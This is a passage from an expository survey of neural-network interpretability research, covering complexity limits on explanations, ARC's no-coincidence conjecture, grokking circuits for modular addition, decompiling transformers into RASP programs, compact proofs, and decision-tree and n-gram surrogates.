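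Interventions would provide better evidence. For example, researchers could train two copies of a model on different sets of invented people and try to swap the stored facts between them. If replacing one identifiable part changed the answers about people and nothing else, that part would be the table. They would then have to find a short description of the rest of the network and check that it predicts the model's behaviour with either table.

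Engineers can also design a model from the start to store explicit facts separately. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes designs that keep these facts in an external memory, where people can update them. But the weights of such a model still contain implicit knowledge, which is the part that needs explaining.

### Finding an explanation that exists

A short explanation might exist but be too hard to find. In 2020 Pablo Barceló and colleagues compared how much computation it takes to answer questions about different kinds of models with yes-or-no inputs.

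Suppose a model refuses someone a loan, and the applicant wants to know the smallest number of answers on the form that would have to change to get the loan. If the model is a decision tree, we can count the conditions the applicant fails on the path to each leaf that grants the loan, then take the lowest count. The time this takes grows only moderately with the size of the tree.

For a network with several layers, the same question is NP-complete, so no fast method works for every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. The question is this hard because a ReLU network can compute any logical formula, with output 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. If the output is 0 for some input, asking whether any change to the input would make it 1 is the same as asking whether the formula can ever be true, which was the first problem proved to be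 NP-complete.

Trees don't have the advantage on every question:

| Question | Decision tree | Single threshold unit | Network with several layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses the decision? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| If part of the form is blank, how many ways of filling it in lead to a loan? | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of answers that guarantees the decision, whatever the others are? | Hard | Easy | Even harder than for a tree |

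"Easy" here means that the time grows at most polynomially with the size of the model. This guarantee is of little use for a tree with 4 × 10^29 leaves. Converting a network into a tree to answer such questions may only move the difficulty to the conversion.

Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham carried out a similar analysis for circuits in 2025, using feed-forward networks without attention. They call a circuit sufficient for an input if it gives the same output as the whole network when the rest of the network is removed. A network with only 300 units has 2^300, or about 10^90, possible sets of units, which is too many to try. They proved that finding the smallest sufficient circuit is NP-hard for a single input, and harder still if the circuit must work for all inputs. Many versions of the problem remain hard even if an approximate answer is enough.

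They also found that some less ambitious goals are easy. For example, one can remove units until the output changes and then put the last one back. The resulting circuit contains at least one necessary unit, but it may also contain many unnecessary ones.

All of these results concern the worst case. The hard networks in the proofs encode difficult logic problems, and training may never produce anything like them. Computers routinely solve very large logic problems from industry even though the general problem is NP-complete. But nobody has proved that trained networks are easy cases, and somebody could deliberately make a network hard to analyse. According to the Alignment Research Center, most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble any program so that nobody can efficiently learn more from the code than from its inputs and outputs. Somebody could scramble a network the same way,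 so the center plans to observe structure as training builds it into the weights.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

The center is still optimistic that explanations exist, because of a principle proposed by the mathematician Timothy Gowers. Gowers suggests that if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation.

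The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a conjecture about reversible circuits. These are circuits of logic gates in which no two inputs ever lead to the same output. Let *C* be such a circuit with 3*n* input bits and 3*n* output bits. It has the property *P* if it never turns an input whose last *n* bits are all zero into an output whose last *n* bits are all zero. The conjecture is that there exists an algorithm *V*, which runs in polynomial time and receives *C* together with a string of advice, such that:

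- for every *C* with the property *P*, some advice of length polynomial in the size of *C* makes *V* accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no such advice exists.

For *n* = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each of these inputs would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,000 such outputs. The probability of getting none is roughly e^(−1024), or 10^(−445), so a circuit that has the property is very unlikely to have it by chance.

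Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. If a circuit flips every bit, an input that ends in zeros always leads to an output that ends in ones. Anyone who notices this can confirm the property without trying a million inputs. If the conjecture is true, every circuit with the property has evidence of this kind that *V* can check in reasonable time, while almost no random circuits have such evidence.

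The evidence doesn't have to be a proof. A circuit that leaves the first *n* bits alone and thoroughly scrambles the rest has about a 37% chance of having the property. Pointing out the untouched bits should be enough for *V* to accept it, even though many similar circuits lack the property. *V* can make such mistakes, provided it doesn't make them for too many random circuits. If the conjecture required 100% instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false.

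Under the principle, slightly unusual events need a reason only if many more of them happen than expected by chance. Hilton, a researcher at the center, gives the example of events that take 10 bits to specify and should each happen 1% of the time. There are about 1,000 such events, so around 10 of them should happen by chance alone.

Opinions about the conjecture differ. *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* proves that the conjecture and one plausible extra assumption together imply much stronger versions of the conjecture. The informal notes *refuting NCP* argue that the principle should hold for many compressible systems, but not in general.

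A trained network also does something very surprising, since it predicts text far better than a network with random weights. The Alignment Research Center expects the network's structure to explain this, for the same reason. The conjecture covers only one property of reversible circuits, so a proof would support the claim about networks only by analogy. The center says that if the conjecture turned out to be false, it might lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense and change its research direction.

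Even if networks have such explanations, people may not be able to read them. The advice only has to pass an algorithm's check, and it may be as long as the circuit's description or longer. For a network with 27 billion parameters, advice of about that length would fill millions of pages. It also might not identify any structure that has a natural interpretation. The center wants to use its explanations in automatic tests, such as estimates of how often a model will fail badly. It doesn't look for explanations that humans can understand, because it considers it unsafe to assume that the structures relevant to safety will be understandable. The Principle of Explanatory Optimism, by contrast, requires explanations that a person can grasp.

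The conjecture also doesn't imply that anyone can find the advice. Checking a given string may be fast even if finding the right one takes exponential time. The Alignment Research Center says it doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of how to identify structure and use it to correct an estimate of what a network does.

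## Laboratory experiments: small transformers turned into programs

Researchers need experiments to find out whether ordinary training produces networks with short, readable explanations. They train small networks on tasks that people already know how to solve, such as adding, copying or sorting, and then try to recover each network's method from its weights.

### Addition on a clock face

The best-known early success concerns modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained small transformers on this task in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on their work, the transformer had one layer and the clock had 113 hours, giving only 113² = 12,769 possible questions. Such a network first memorises the training examples.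 Much later, it suddenly starts to answer the other questions correctly too, which researchers call grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out that the network turns each number into an angle. For a whole number *k*, called the frequency, let *w* = 2π*k*/113. The network represents *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), does the same for *b*, and combines them with the identity

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

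and the matching one for the sine. This amounts to turning the hand of a clock by one angle and then by the other. Each possible answer *c* gets a score proportional to cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is the correct sum. With a single frequency, the best wrong answers would score about 0.998 times as much as the right one. The network therefore adds up the scores for several frequencies, because a wrong answer that nearly ties at one frequency falls behind at others. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) gives the number of frequencies as three to eight.

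Nanda and colleagues checked this account by looking for the sine and cosine patterns in the weights and activations, and by removing frequencies to see how the predictions changed. They also used it to follow the training, and found that the trigonometric circuit grew gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers, which disappeared later. The sudden improvement therefore had a gradual cause that could not be seen from the outputs alone.

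*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) showed that very similar networks often use a different method. The method above, called the Clock, multiplies the sines and cosines of the two numbers. The Pizza method adds the two points on the circle instead:

(cos *wa* + cos *wb*, sin *wa* + sin *wb*) = 2 cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) · (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2))

The last bracket depends only on *a* + *b*, so all pairs with the same sum give points on the same line through the centre, and the network can compute the sum from that line. If *a* and *b* are almost opposite each other on the circle, the point is too close to the centre to identify the line clearly, and the network has to use other frequencies as well. Which of the two methods a network learns changes sharply with its width and the strength of its attention, and networks often contain several imperfect copies of the Pizza method.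 So even for clock addition, knowing the task and the network's design isn't enough to know which algorithm it uses.

Networks trained on modular multiplication at first looked much less readable, because the same analysis found that they used all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to how the networks were analyzed. Every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3 on a clock with seven hours: 2 is 3², 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents 2 and 3 to get 3⁵, which is 5. In terms of these exponents, the network uses only a few frequencies and does ordinary clock addition, so how readable a network looks can depend on the concepts used to describe it.

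### A programming language modelled on the transformer

Nanda and colleagues had to discover the role of trigonometry themselves, and someone studying a network that sorts would have to start again. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents a largely automatic method that applies to many tasks.

RASP is a small programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021. Its main operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. "Select" determines which positions each position reads from, and "aggregate" averages a value over those positions, so together they act as an attention head. An "element-wise" operation applies a function at each position separately, like a feed-forward unit. Theorists had used RASP to work out what transformers could do, but their work didn't show that trained transformers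 contain such programs.

Huang and colleagues use their own version, D-RASP ("decompiled RASP"), which calculates mixing weights with the same exponential formula as a transformer. A program starts with two variables. At each position, *token* is a list with a 1 for the symbol at that position and 0 for every other symbol in the vocabulary, and *pos* marks the position in the same way. The vector that enters the first layer of the transformer is

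**E** · *token* + **P** · *pos*

where **E** and **P** are the matrices of token and position vectors. An attention score multiplies one such sum by another, with the head's query and key matrices in between. Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term has its own table of numbers, which the program uses in a "select" operation.

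These tables are much easier to read than the original weights. For an alphabet of 26 letters, the token-with-token table has 26 rows and 26 columns, each labeled with a letter, and each entry gives how strongly one letter attends to another. The table is the same size whether the network's vectors have 16 entries or 256. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change the tables either, because the rotation cancels out in the multiplication. By comparison, Merrill and Sabharwal's translation into logic simulates the individual bits of a transformer's vectors, which have no such labels.

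The same steps work for every later layer. Huang and colleagues prove that the resulting program computes exactly the same function as a GPT-2-style transformer if fixed numbers can replace the standard deviations by which layer normalization divides, without changing the output. Trained networks satisfy this condition only approximately, if at all. Huang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which language models lost little performance when researchers fine-tuned them to meet it.

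The exact program is still not an explanation. It contains every feed-forward unit as an unexplained function, and it can be extremely long.

### From 16 million lines to three

Huang and colleagues trained two networks to find the most frequent letter in a string. One had a single layer, and its exact program has 56 lines. The other had four layers with four heads each, and its exact program has 16,201,616 lines.

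The difference is so large because each path through the network has its own variable. Every head makes a new version of every existing variable, so four heads turn two variables into ten. The method then tries to split the feed-forward unit into one function for each variable, which doubles the number of variables to 20. Each layer therefore multiplies the number by ten, and the fourth layer starts with 2,000. Each head in that layer needs a "select" line for every pair of variables, or 4 million lines per head and 16 million in total. By the same formula, a program for the smallest GPT-2 model, with 12 layers of 12 heads, would have about 6 × 10^32 lines.

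Huang and colleagues shorten a program by giving each connection in the network a gate that training can open or close. A closed gate replaces the signal with a constant that doesn't depend on the input. Training adjusts the gates and constants to keep the outputs close to those of the original network, with a penalty for every open gate. It starts with connections between whole components, because closing one of these removes every path that runs through it. It then separates the paths that remain, which avoids writing out all 16 million lines.

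In the last step, the method tries to replace each remaining table or function with a simple operation from a library. One operation selects the positions where the key equals the query, and another keeps only the largest entry of a list. The method accepts a replacement if the program still matches the network closely enough.

For both of the networks that find the most frequent letter, three lines remain:

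```
1  a1 = average of token over all positions so far
2  score of each letter = its share in a1
3  prediction = the scores, turned into probabilities
```

For the string "abaca", line 1 gives shares of 3/5 for *a* and 1/5 each for *b* and *c*, if we ignore the start and end markers. These shares come from uniform attention, the same method that solves majority, but here nobody built it into the network by hand.

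### The copying program, line by line

Another network copies a string in which no token occurs twice. It has two layers with one head each. Its input might be a start marker, the numbers 14, 23, 6 and 9, and a separator, and it should then write the same four numbers and an end marker. In slightly simplified notation, the program that Huang and colleagues extracted is:

```
1  s1 = select the position just before the current one
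2  a1 = aggregate token over s1
3  s2 = select the positions where a1 equals the current token
4  a2 = aggregate token over s2
5  scores1 = a2
6  scores2 = a bonus for the end marker
7  prediction = scores1 + scores2, turned into probabilities
```

Lines 1 and 2 note at each position which token came just before it:

| Token | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | start marker | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 |

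Suppose the network has just written 14. Line 3 finds the position where *a1* is 14, which holds 23. Line 4 fetches the 23, line 5 gives it a high score, and line 7 makes it the prediction. When the current token is 23, the same lines fetch 6, and when it is 6, they fetch 9. An exception in line 3 handles the separator, after which the program must produce the first number. After the final 9, the only match is the separator, so no number gets a high score and the bonus in line 6 makes the end marker the prediction.

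The program used only operations from the library and agreed with the network on 94% of the test strings. Lines 3 and 4 describe an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and retrieves the token that followed it. Researchers had already found such heads in real language models and suspected that copying worked this way.

The program also suggests that copying should fail when tokens repeat. If 14 occurs twice in the string, line 3 finds two matches and line 4 mixes the tokens that followed them. Huang and colleagues also trained networks on strings of only two symbols, which contain many repeats. None of these networks learned a method that worked on longer strings, and the best of them got every string of more than 100 symbols wrong.

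Another extracted program handles brackets nested up to four deep. It averages the tokens seen so far, which gives the shares of opening and closing brackets but not their numbers, and the depth limit depends on the numbers. The program gets around this by using the start marker, which occurs exactly once and so has a share of one divided by the length. After two opening brackets and one closing bracket, the brackets' shares are 2/4 and 1/4, and the start marker's share is 1/4. The brackets' shares differ by one start-marker share, so the depth is 1. Another opening bracket may follow as long as the difference is less than four start-marker shares. Huang and colleagues inferred this rule from the feed-forward unit's responses to sample inputs, since no operation in their library matched it.

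### Which networks the method could convert

Huang and colleagues trained networks on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 150. A conversion counted as successful if the program agreed with the network on at least 90% of randomly chosen strings, and a single different prediction counted as disagreement on the whole string. Some tasks were algorithmic, such as sorting or copying. Others involved formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as strings with an even number of *a*'s. In these tasks, the network had to indicate which symbols could come next.

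| | Tasks | A network generalised to longer strings | Successful conversion among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Formal languages | 17 | 14 | 9 |

The method never succeeded on tasks where no network generalised. Huang and colleagues had expected this, because they hypothesised that a transformer generalises to longer inputs when it has learned a short RASP program, since such a program works for any length. If a network has instead learned many special cases for short strings, these need not work for long ones, and there may be no short program to extract.

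The link between generalising and having a short program isn't perfect. The method failed on five languages even though their networks had excellent results on long strings. These networks depended on layer normalization in a way that fixed numbers could not reproduce. The method converted the networks for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep but not the one for depth 3. The difficulty of the language can't explain this, so it probably depends on which solution the network learned. Huang and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of the eight algorithmic tasks, changing only the random starting point. One task was to copy strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens occurs twice. All ten networks generalised, but the method converted only seven. On a task with three interleaved majority problems, none of the ten networks generalised, but the method converted two.

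Huang and colleagues tested whether the failures came from asking the program to imitate a network's mistakes on long strings. They used six networks that were almost perfect on short strings and bad on long ones. When the program only had to match the network on short strings, the method worked for three of them. It still couldn't simplify the process that the other three used to get the right answers on short strings.

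Some of the successes are less impressive than the totals suggest. One of the nine converted languages contains only strings of 1s, and its program is a single line that ignores the input. Two others need only the current token and no attention. Across the programs for all tasks, library operations replaced 34% of the "select" operations and 19% of the feed-forward functions. A person has to interpret the rest from tables and sample inputs. The replacements can also reduce a program's agreement with the network. Agreement fell from 92% to 80% for one network on the interleaved majority task and from 94% to 86% for one on counting, so the most readable version of each program fails the 90% standard.

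It is also unclear whether the programs go through the same steps as the networks. The surviving lines come from the network's own weights, which is a great advantage over a program that only imitates its outputs. But the pruning also trains constants, and sometimes new feed-forward functions, to make the outputs match, and these could compensate for something removed by mistake. It is somewhat reassuring that the ten networks for the most frequent letter all gave the same program, even though their pruned connections differed.

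Even a correct program may describe a network at only one point in its training. Huang and colleagues studied a network that copies strings without repeated pairs. An early version matched the current token and the previous token separately, then added the two scores. In the final version, a feed-forward unit first combined three tokens into one variable, which makes the program harder to read. The two versions were about equally accurate.

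### Networks designed to be readable

Researchers can restrict a network so that it has to learn a program, rather than searching an ordinary network for one. Dan Friedman and colleagues did this in 2023 with Transformer Programs. In these networks, each variable can take only a limited set of distinct values, and each attention head reads from one position rather than from a weighted mixture of positions. The heads write their outputs side by side instead of adding them together, which Huang and colleagues describe as a "disentangled residual stream". After training, software can translate the network directly into a Python program.

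The restrictions make such a network harder to train, because training normally changes weights in tiny steps, which doesn't suit variables that jump from one value to another. The resulting program can also be too long or too strange for a person to follow, even if it is valid Python.

In November 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried a less drastic restriction. They trained transformers on Python code and forced nearly all the weights to be zero, so that each unit was connected to only a few others. They then removed as much of the network as possible while keeping its performance on one simple task. One such task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In the remaining circuit, one unit detects a quotation mark and another distinguishes the two kinds. An attention head then copies this information to the end of the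 text, where the network predicts the matching mark.

For such tasks, the circuits were much smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predict text about equally well. But at a given size, a network with more zeros is a worse language model. Making the network larger compensates for some of this loss but requires much more computation. Gao and colleagues had not shown that the approach works for models close to the size of commercial ones. They also described circuits only for selected tasks, which is far less than converting the whole network.

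Both groups' results show that models can be trained for readability. They don't explain existing models, because an ordinary transformer might solve the same task differently. In modular addition, even changing the strength of attention can lead to a different algorithm.

### Measuring an explanation by the proof it allows

An explanation of a network should let us draw conclusions about its behaviour without trying every input. Jason Gross and colleagues made this idea precise in 2024 with compact proofs. They try to use an explanation to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy, and they judge the explanation by how short the proof is and how close the bound is to the real accuracy.

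Suppose a transformer has to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how the network works.

Now suppose someone discovers that the network's single attention head gives larger numbers higher scores and copies the number it attends to. A table of 64 scores is enough to check the first part of this claim. If each number scores at least 5 points more than the next smaller one, the largest number in any input receives at least

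1 / (1 + 3 · exp(−5)) ≈ 0.98

of the attention, because at most three smaller numbers compete with it. This one line covers all 16.8 million inputs. The rest of the proof has to show that the remaining 2% of the attention can never change the answer.

That last step is difficult for real networks because their weights contain small irregularities that aren't part of the explanation. These may mostly cancel out in practice, but a short proof has to allow for the possibility that they all add up. Gross and colleagues proved accuracy bounds in many different ways for small transformers that find the largest of several numbers. Shorter proofs tended to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave better bounds. But they found that small errors with no recognisable structure accumulate, and they regard this as a main obstacle to proofs for larger networks.

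An advantage of this measure is that nobody has to judge whether an explanation feels illuminating. It also fits the idea that an explanation should compress a network's behaviour. But a proof that is short for a computer can be unreadable for a person. A mediocre bound is also ambiguous, since it may mean either that the explanation is wrong or that the proof's treatment of the noise was too conservative.

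### A network with 432 parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) considers a network explained when someone can estimate its accuracy by reasoning from the weights, and doesn't require a proof. Researchers can test their methods on ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters.

ARC has spent the most time on networks that read a sequence of numbers one by one and must give the position of the second largest. The smallest has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. It gets about one sequence in 13,000 wrong. ARC derived nearly the same error rate from the weights with a handful of calculations. Estimating the rate by testing the network would take tens of thousands of random sequences.

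The analysis also led to a version of the network that makes no errors. It has two hidden units, and after it has read *x*₀ and then *x*₁, they hold

ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₀) and ReLU(*x*₀ − *x*₁)

The score for the first position is the first value minus the second, *x*₁ − *x*₀, and the score for the other position is the negative of that. If *x*₁ is larger, the first position correctly gets the higher score.

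To decide whether it fully understands a network, the center adds up how surprising the facts in its explanation are. Checking one yes-or-no fact that could have turned out either way counts as one bit of surprise. An explanation is complete if the total is no more than the amount of selection training needed to find the network. For the network with 10 parameters, checking signs and sizes adds 18 bits, and finding that certain pairs of coefficients are almost exactly equal adds another 22. The center considers it plausible that training needed about 40 bits of selection to find this network, mostly because those coefficients had to be so nearly equal.

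It believes it also more or less understands a 32-parameter network that takes three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. The next network it has studied closely has 432 parameters and 16 hidden units, takes ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Considerable effort has not produced a full explanation of the larger network.

The center did find some structure in it. One unit approximately holds the largest number so far, not counting the latest one, and another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. Other units hold the largest number when one particular position is left out, which is useful because leaving out the largest number makes the second largest the maximum. The center used this idea to build a network by hand with 22 hidden units that is right 99% of the time. But it found clear roles for only 5 of the 16 units in the trained network, and the other 11 have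 many more connections. It also could not account for the errors in its approximations. Checking every linear piece of the network, as the center did for the smallest network, would take too long because the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of steps.

In the August talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described such networks as remarkably challenging to interpret fully. The center would consider it a major breakthrough if someone could estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as precisely as random testing does with the same amount of computation.

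By contrast, the four-layer network that finds the most frequent letter has about three million parameters if its feed-forward layers have the usual width, and Huang and colleagues reduced it to a three-line program. The standards differ, since they accept a program that disagrees with the network on up to a tenth of the strings, while the center also wants to account for the network's errors. But the number of parameters is still a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain, because a large network can carry out a simple method redundantly, while a tiny one may need every unit for several purposes at once.

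### From small tasks to language models

Huang and colleagues think their method is unlikely to turn a whole language model into a simple program, because the training text is so varied and includes grammar and knowledge of the world. A more realistic hope is that a language model contains separate programs for individual algorithmic tasks. Induction heads give this idea some support, since they work in the same way as part of the copying program. Huang and colleagues leave the search for more such programs to future work.

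A practical obstacle is that a language model may use the same components for one task and thousands of others. In the laboratory, researchers can remove everything that doesn't affect sorting and still explain the whole model. Doing the same to a language model might leave a circuit that correctly explains how it sorts lists of numbers but is misleading about what the circuit's components do in other texts.

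The laboratory tasks also have known solutions. People knew how to sort numbers before anyone trained a network to do it, and the library of simple operations contains the kind of steps these solutions need. Nobody has a comparable list of steps for judging whether a joke suits a letter of condolence. If a method failed to find a short program for that, researchers could not easily tell whether no such program exists or their library lacks the right concepts, as happened for a time with modular multiplication.

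The Alignment Research Center argues that fully understanding its tiny networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding large language models, which can easily perform the same tasks. This is persuasive if "fully" means accounting for nearly all of a model's accuracy, but less so for more modest goals. For example, an auditor checking whether a model contains a hidden keyword may not need to explain every error the model makes in finding the second-largest number.

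## Imitation experiments: trees and rules trained to copy a network

Extracting a program from a network's weights requires working out how thousands of parts interact, which gets much harder as networks grow. Another approach is to train a simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate the network's outputs. This works for any network one can run, even if its weights are secret.

### How to make and test a surrogate

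Researchers collect or generate a large number of inputs and run the network on each. They then fit a decision tree or a set of rules to the network's outputs instead of the correct answers. Finally, they run both models on new inputs and measure how often the outputs match, which they call fidelity. Fidelity differs from accuracy because a faithful copy repeats the network's mistakes, such as classifying a dangerous tumour as harmless.

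The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) uses the term "complete fidelity" for agreement on all possible inputs, which an exact conversion achieves. A single fidelity figure for a finite set of inputs can hide groups of inputs on which the tree often disagrees with the network. Suppose that 90% of the inputs reach one leaf of a tree, where it agrees with the network 99% of the time, and the rest reach another, where it agrees 59% of the time. Overall fidelity is 95%, but the tree is an unreliable guide to the network for inputs that reach the second leaf. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for reasoning about such trees, therefore uses the fidelity at each leaf as a measure of confidence.

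### From heart disease to handwritten digits

An ordinary tree-building program chooses each question by looking at the training examples that reach that point in the tree. With 1,000 examples and questions that split them evenly, only about eight remain after seven questions. TREPAN, the method in Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), avoids this shortage by generating new examples that satisfy all the conditions on the path so far and having the network classify them. It considers at least 1,000 examples before choosing each question. It first extends the tree at the points where many inputs arrive and the tree often disagrees with the network. A question can also combine conditions, for example by asking whether at least two out of three hold.

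They tested TREPAN on four tasks, using networks with at most one layer of hidden units and no more than 40 units in it. For comparison, they trained trees on the original data with two other programs. The table gives the better of these two for each task:

| Task | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of the imitating tree | Accuracy of a tree trained without the network | Fidelity of the imitating tree |
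|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 74.6% | 94.1% |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

The imitating trees had only 9 to 12 questions on average, and on all four tasks they were more accurate than trees trained without a network. But an accurate tree can still be a poor guide to the network's mistakes. On the task about promoters, which are stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene, the tree repeated only about 40% of the network's mistakes. This figure follows from the table because the task has only two possible answers, so whenever the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right.

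Twenty years later, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, tried imitation on images of handwritten digits. In a soft decision tree, each question gives a probability instead of a definite yes or no:

probability of going right = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

Here *x* is the list of pixel values, *w* a list of learned weights, *b* a learned constant, and σ a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Because the probabilities change smoothly with the weights, the tree can learn by the same gradual process as a network. To classify an image, Frosst and Hinton use only the leaf with the highest probability, so the explanation is the series of questions on the path to that leaf.

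The network classified 99.21% of the test images correctly. A tree with eight levels of questions reached at most 94.45% when it learned from the correct labels alone, and 96.76% when it learned from a mixture of the labels and the network's outputs. The imitating tree therefore agreed with the network on between 96% and 97.5% of the images. Imitation closed a smaller share of the accuracy gap when the task was recognising letters from numerical measurements. A group of networks reached 95.9% on that task, the imitating tree 81.0%, and a tree trained without the networks 78.0%.

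These soft trees are oblique, and each question about a digit weighs all 784 pixels, so a path of eight questions contains more than 6,000 weights. A reader can view each question's weights as an image. In a smaller tree, one such image shows that a question separates 3s from 8s by checking the two places where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. A person can understand that image, but the full tree has 255 of them, and some may not show anything recognisable. Frosst and Hinton also say that their tree works in a completely different way from the network, so its purpose is behavioural rather than explanatory faithfulness.

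### Surrogates with language models as authors or subjects

Language models can now write surrogates for other models. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model could only query 32 models that predict outcomes such as a patient's death. The formulas it wrote accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' predictions, compared with 95.9% for a human analyst's surrogates. (Both figures measure predictions as log-odds, a rescaled form of probability.)

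Neural networks were the hardest to imitate. The formulas for them were off by an average of 0.269 in log-odds, which would turn a predicted risk of 10% into about 8% or 13%. The formulas were also long, with a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for the analyst's surrogates. About a fifth of the 128 terms were products of two inputs. The language model's formulas had higher fidelity than the analyst's, but they were about three times as long and probably harder to read.

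Some recent systems produce readable rules without imitating a particular network's decisions. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026), language models write classification rules from data, and the rules then run without the models. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) builds a tree from rules that a language model suggests, and warns that the tree inherits the model's biases. Such rules may be useful, but they don't explain how the language model itself reaches an answer.

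*Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) trains a decision tree to imitate a language model on one narrow job, which is to read reports from a running system and decide how the system should recover from problems. The tree starts with short rules based on the model's answers. When the model's answer to a new report contradicts a rule, the tree adds a question about the first feature in which that report differs from the one the rule came from. The tree acts alone only on rules that the model has confirmed in more than one episode, and passes all other reports to the model. Its questions compare readings with thresholds from the model's instructions, so a person can print the tree and check it. But the method needs reports with a fixed list of readings, which ordinary text doesn't provide.

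### Simple rules for the next token

An old way to predict the next token in ordinary text is to count what followed the same few tokens in a large collection of text. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, measured how often such n-gram rules give the same top prediction as a transformer. Each rule looks at up to seven preceding tokens and, for each one, keeps it, drops it, or allows any token in its place. After "the tired dog", one rule looks up all three words, another looks up "the dog", and a third looks up "the", any word, and "dog". If the training text contains the third pattern 200 times and "slept" follows it 30 times, that rule gives "slept" a probability of 0.15.

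There are 378 rules of this kind. For every token, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's. He also tested a fixed rule, called back-off, which uses the longest run of preceding tokens, up to seven, that occurs in the training text. He used a transformer with 160 million parameters for TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by language models, and one with 1.4 billion for Wikipedia.

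| Agreement with the transformer's top prediction | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 378 rules, chosen separately for each token | 78–79% | 65–68% |
| Back-off rule | 57% | 44% |

Choosing the right rule requires the transformer's own prediction, so the higher figures do not show that n-gram rules could replace the transformer. Choosing this way would always succeed if the set had one rule for each token in the vocabulary and each rule always predicted its own token. Nguyen shows that his result is less trivial, because the best rule's probabilities for all tokens are also much closer to the transformer's than the back-off rule's are. But he calls the result a description and not an explanation, since it gives no way to tell in advance which rule will apply.

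The back-off rule predicts tokens without the transformer, so it counts as a surrogate, but it is a poor one. If its agreements with the transformer on successive tokens were independent, it would match ten TinyStories predictions in a row only about once in 300 attempts. It also needs a database of token sequences from a 480-million-token training text, although the procedure for using it is very simple.

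Nguyen trained five transformers on the same stories in different orders and found that where their predictions were nearly the same, an n-gram rule usually described them well, even for rare sequences. This agreement doesn't identify which rule to use, and a rule that matches the outputs doesn't show that the transformer looks anything up. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) found that transformers are worse than simple counting at learning n-gram models with arbitrary probabilities, which suggests that they don't naturally count.

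### Decision trees that write stories

In *On the Power of Decision Trees in Auto-Regressive Language Modeling*, Gan, Galanti and colleagues (2024) trained decision trees to generate text. The trees learned from the TinyStories dataset rather than from a network, so even a readable version would not explain a transformer. It would, however, show that a readable procedure can model language.

Their system represents each word by a vector of 100 numbers, which a separate program learned from the way words occur together. It combines the vectors of all the words so far into one:

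*v* = Σᵢ α^(*n*−*i*+1) · (vector of word *i*)

Here *n* is the number of words and α is between 0 and 1, so recent words count more. An ensemble of decision trees then predicts the vector of the next word, and the system writes the word whose vector is closest to the prediction. Each split in a tree compares one of the 100 entries of *v* with a threshold.

Gan and colleagues gave the system 100 short story openings and had GPT-4 grade the next 20 words out of ten. The table also shows two transformers trained on the same stories:

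| Model | Grammar | Creativity | Consistency | Plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree ensemble, about 0.3 million nodes | 7.85 | 4.10 | 7.36 | 5.39 |
| Transformer, about 1 million parameters | 4.42 | 2.70 | 6.32 | 3.65 |
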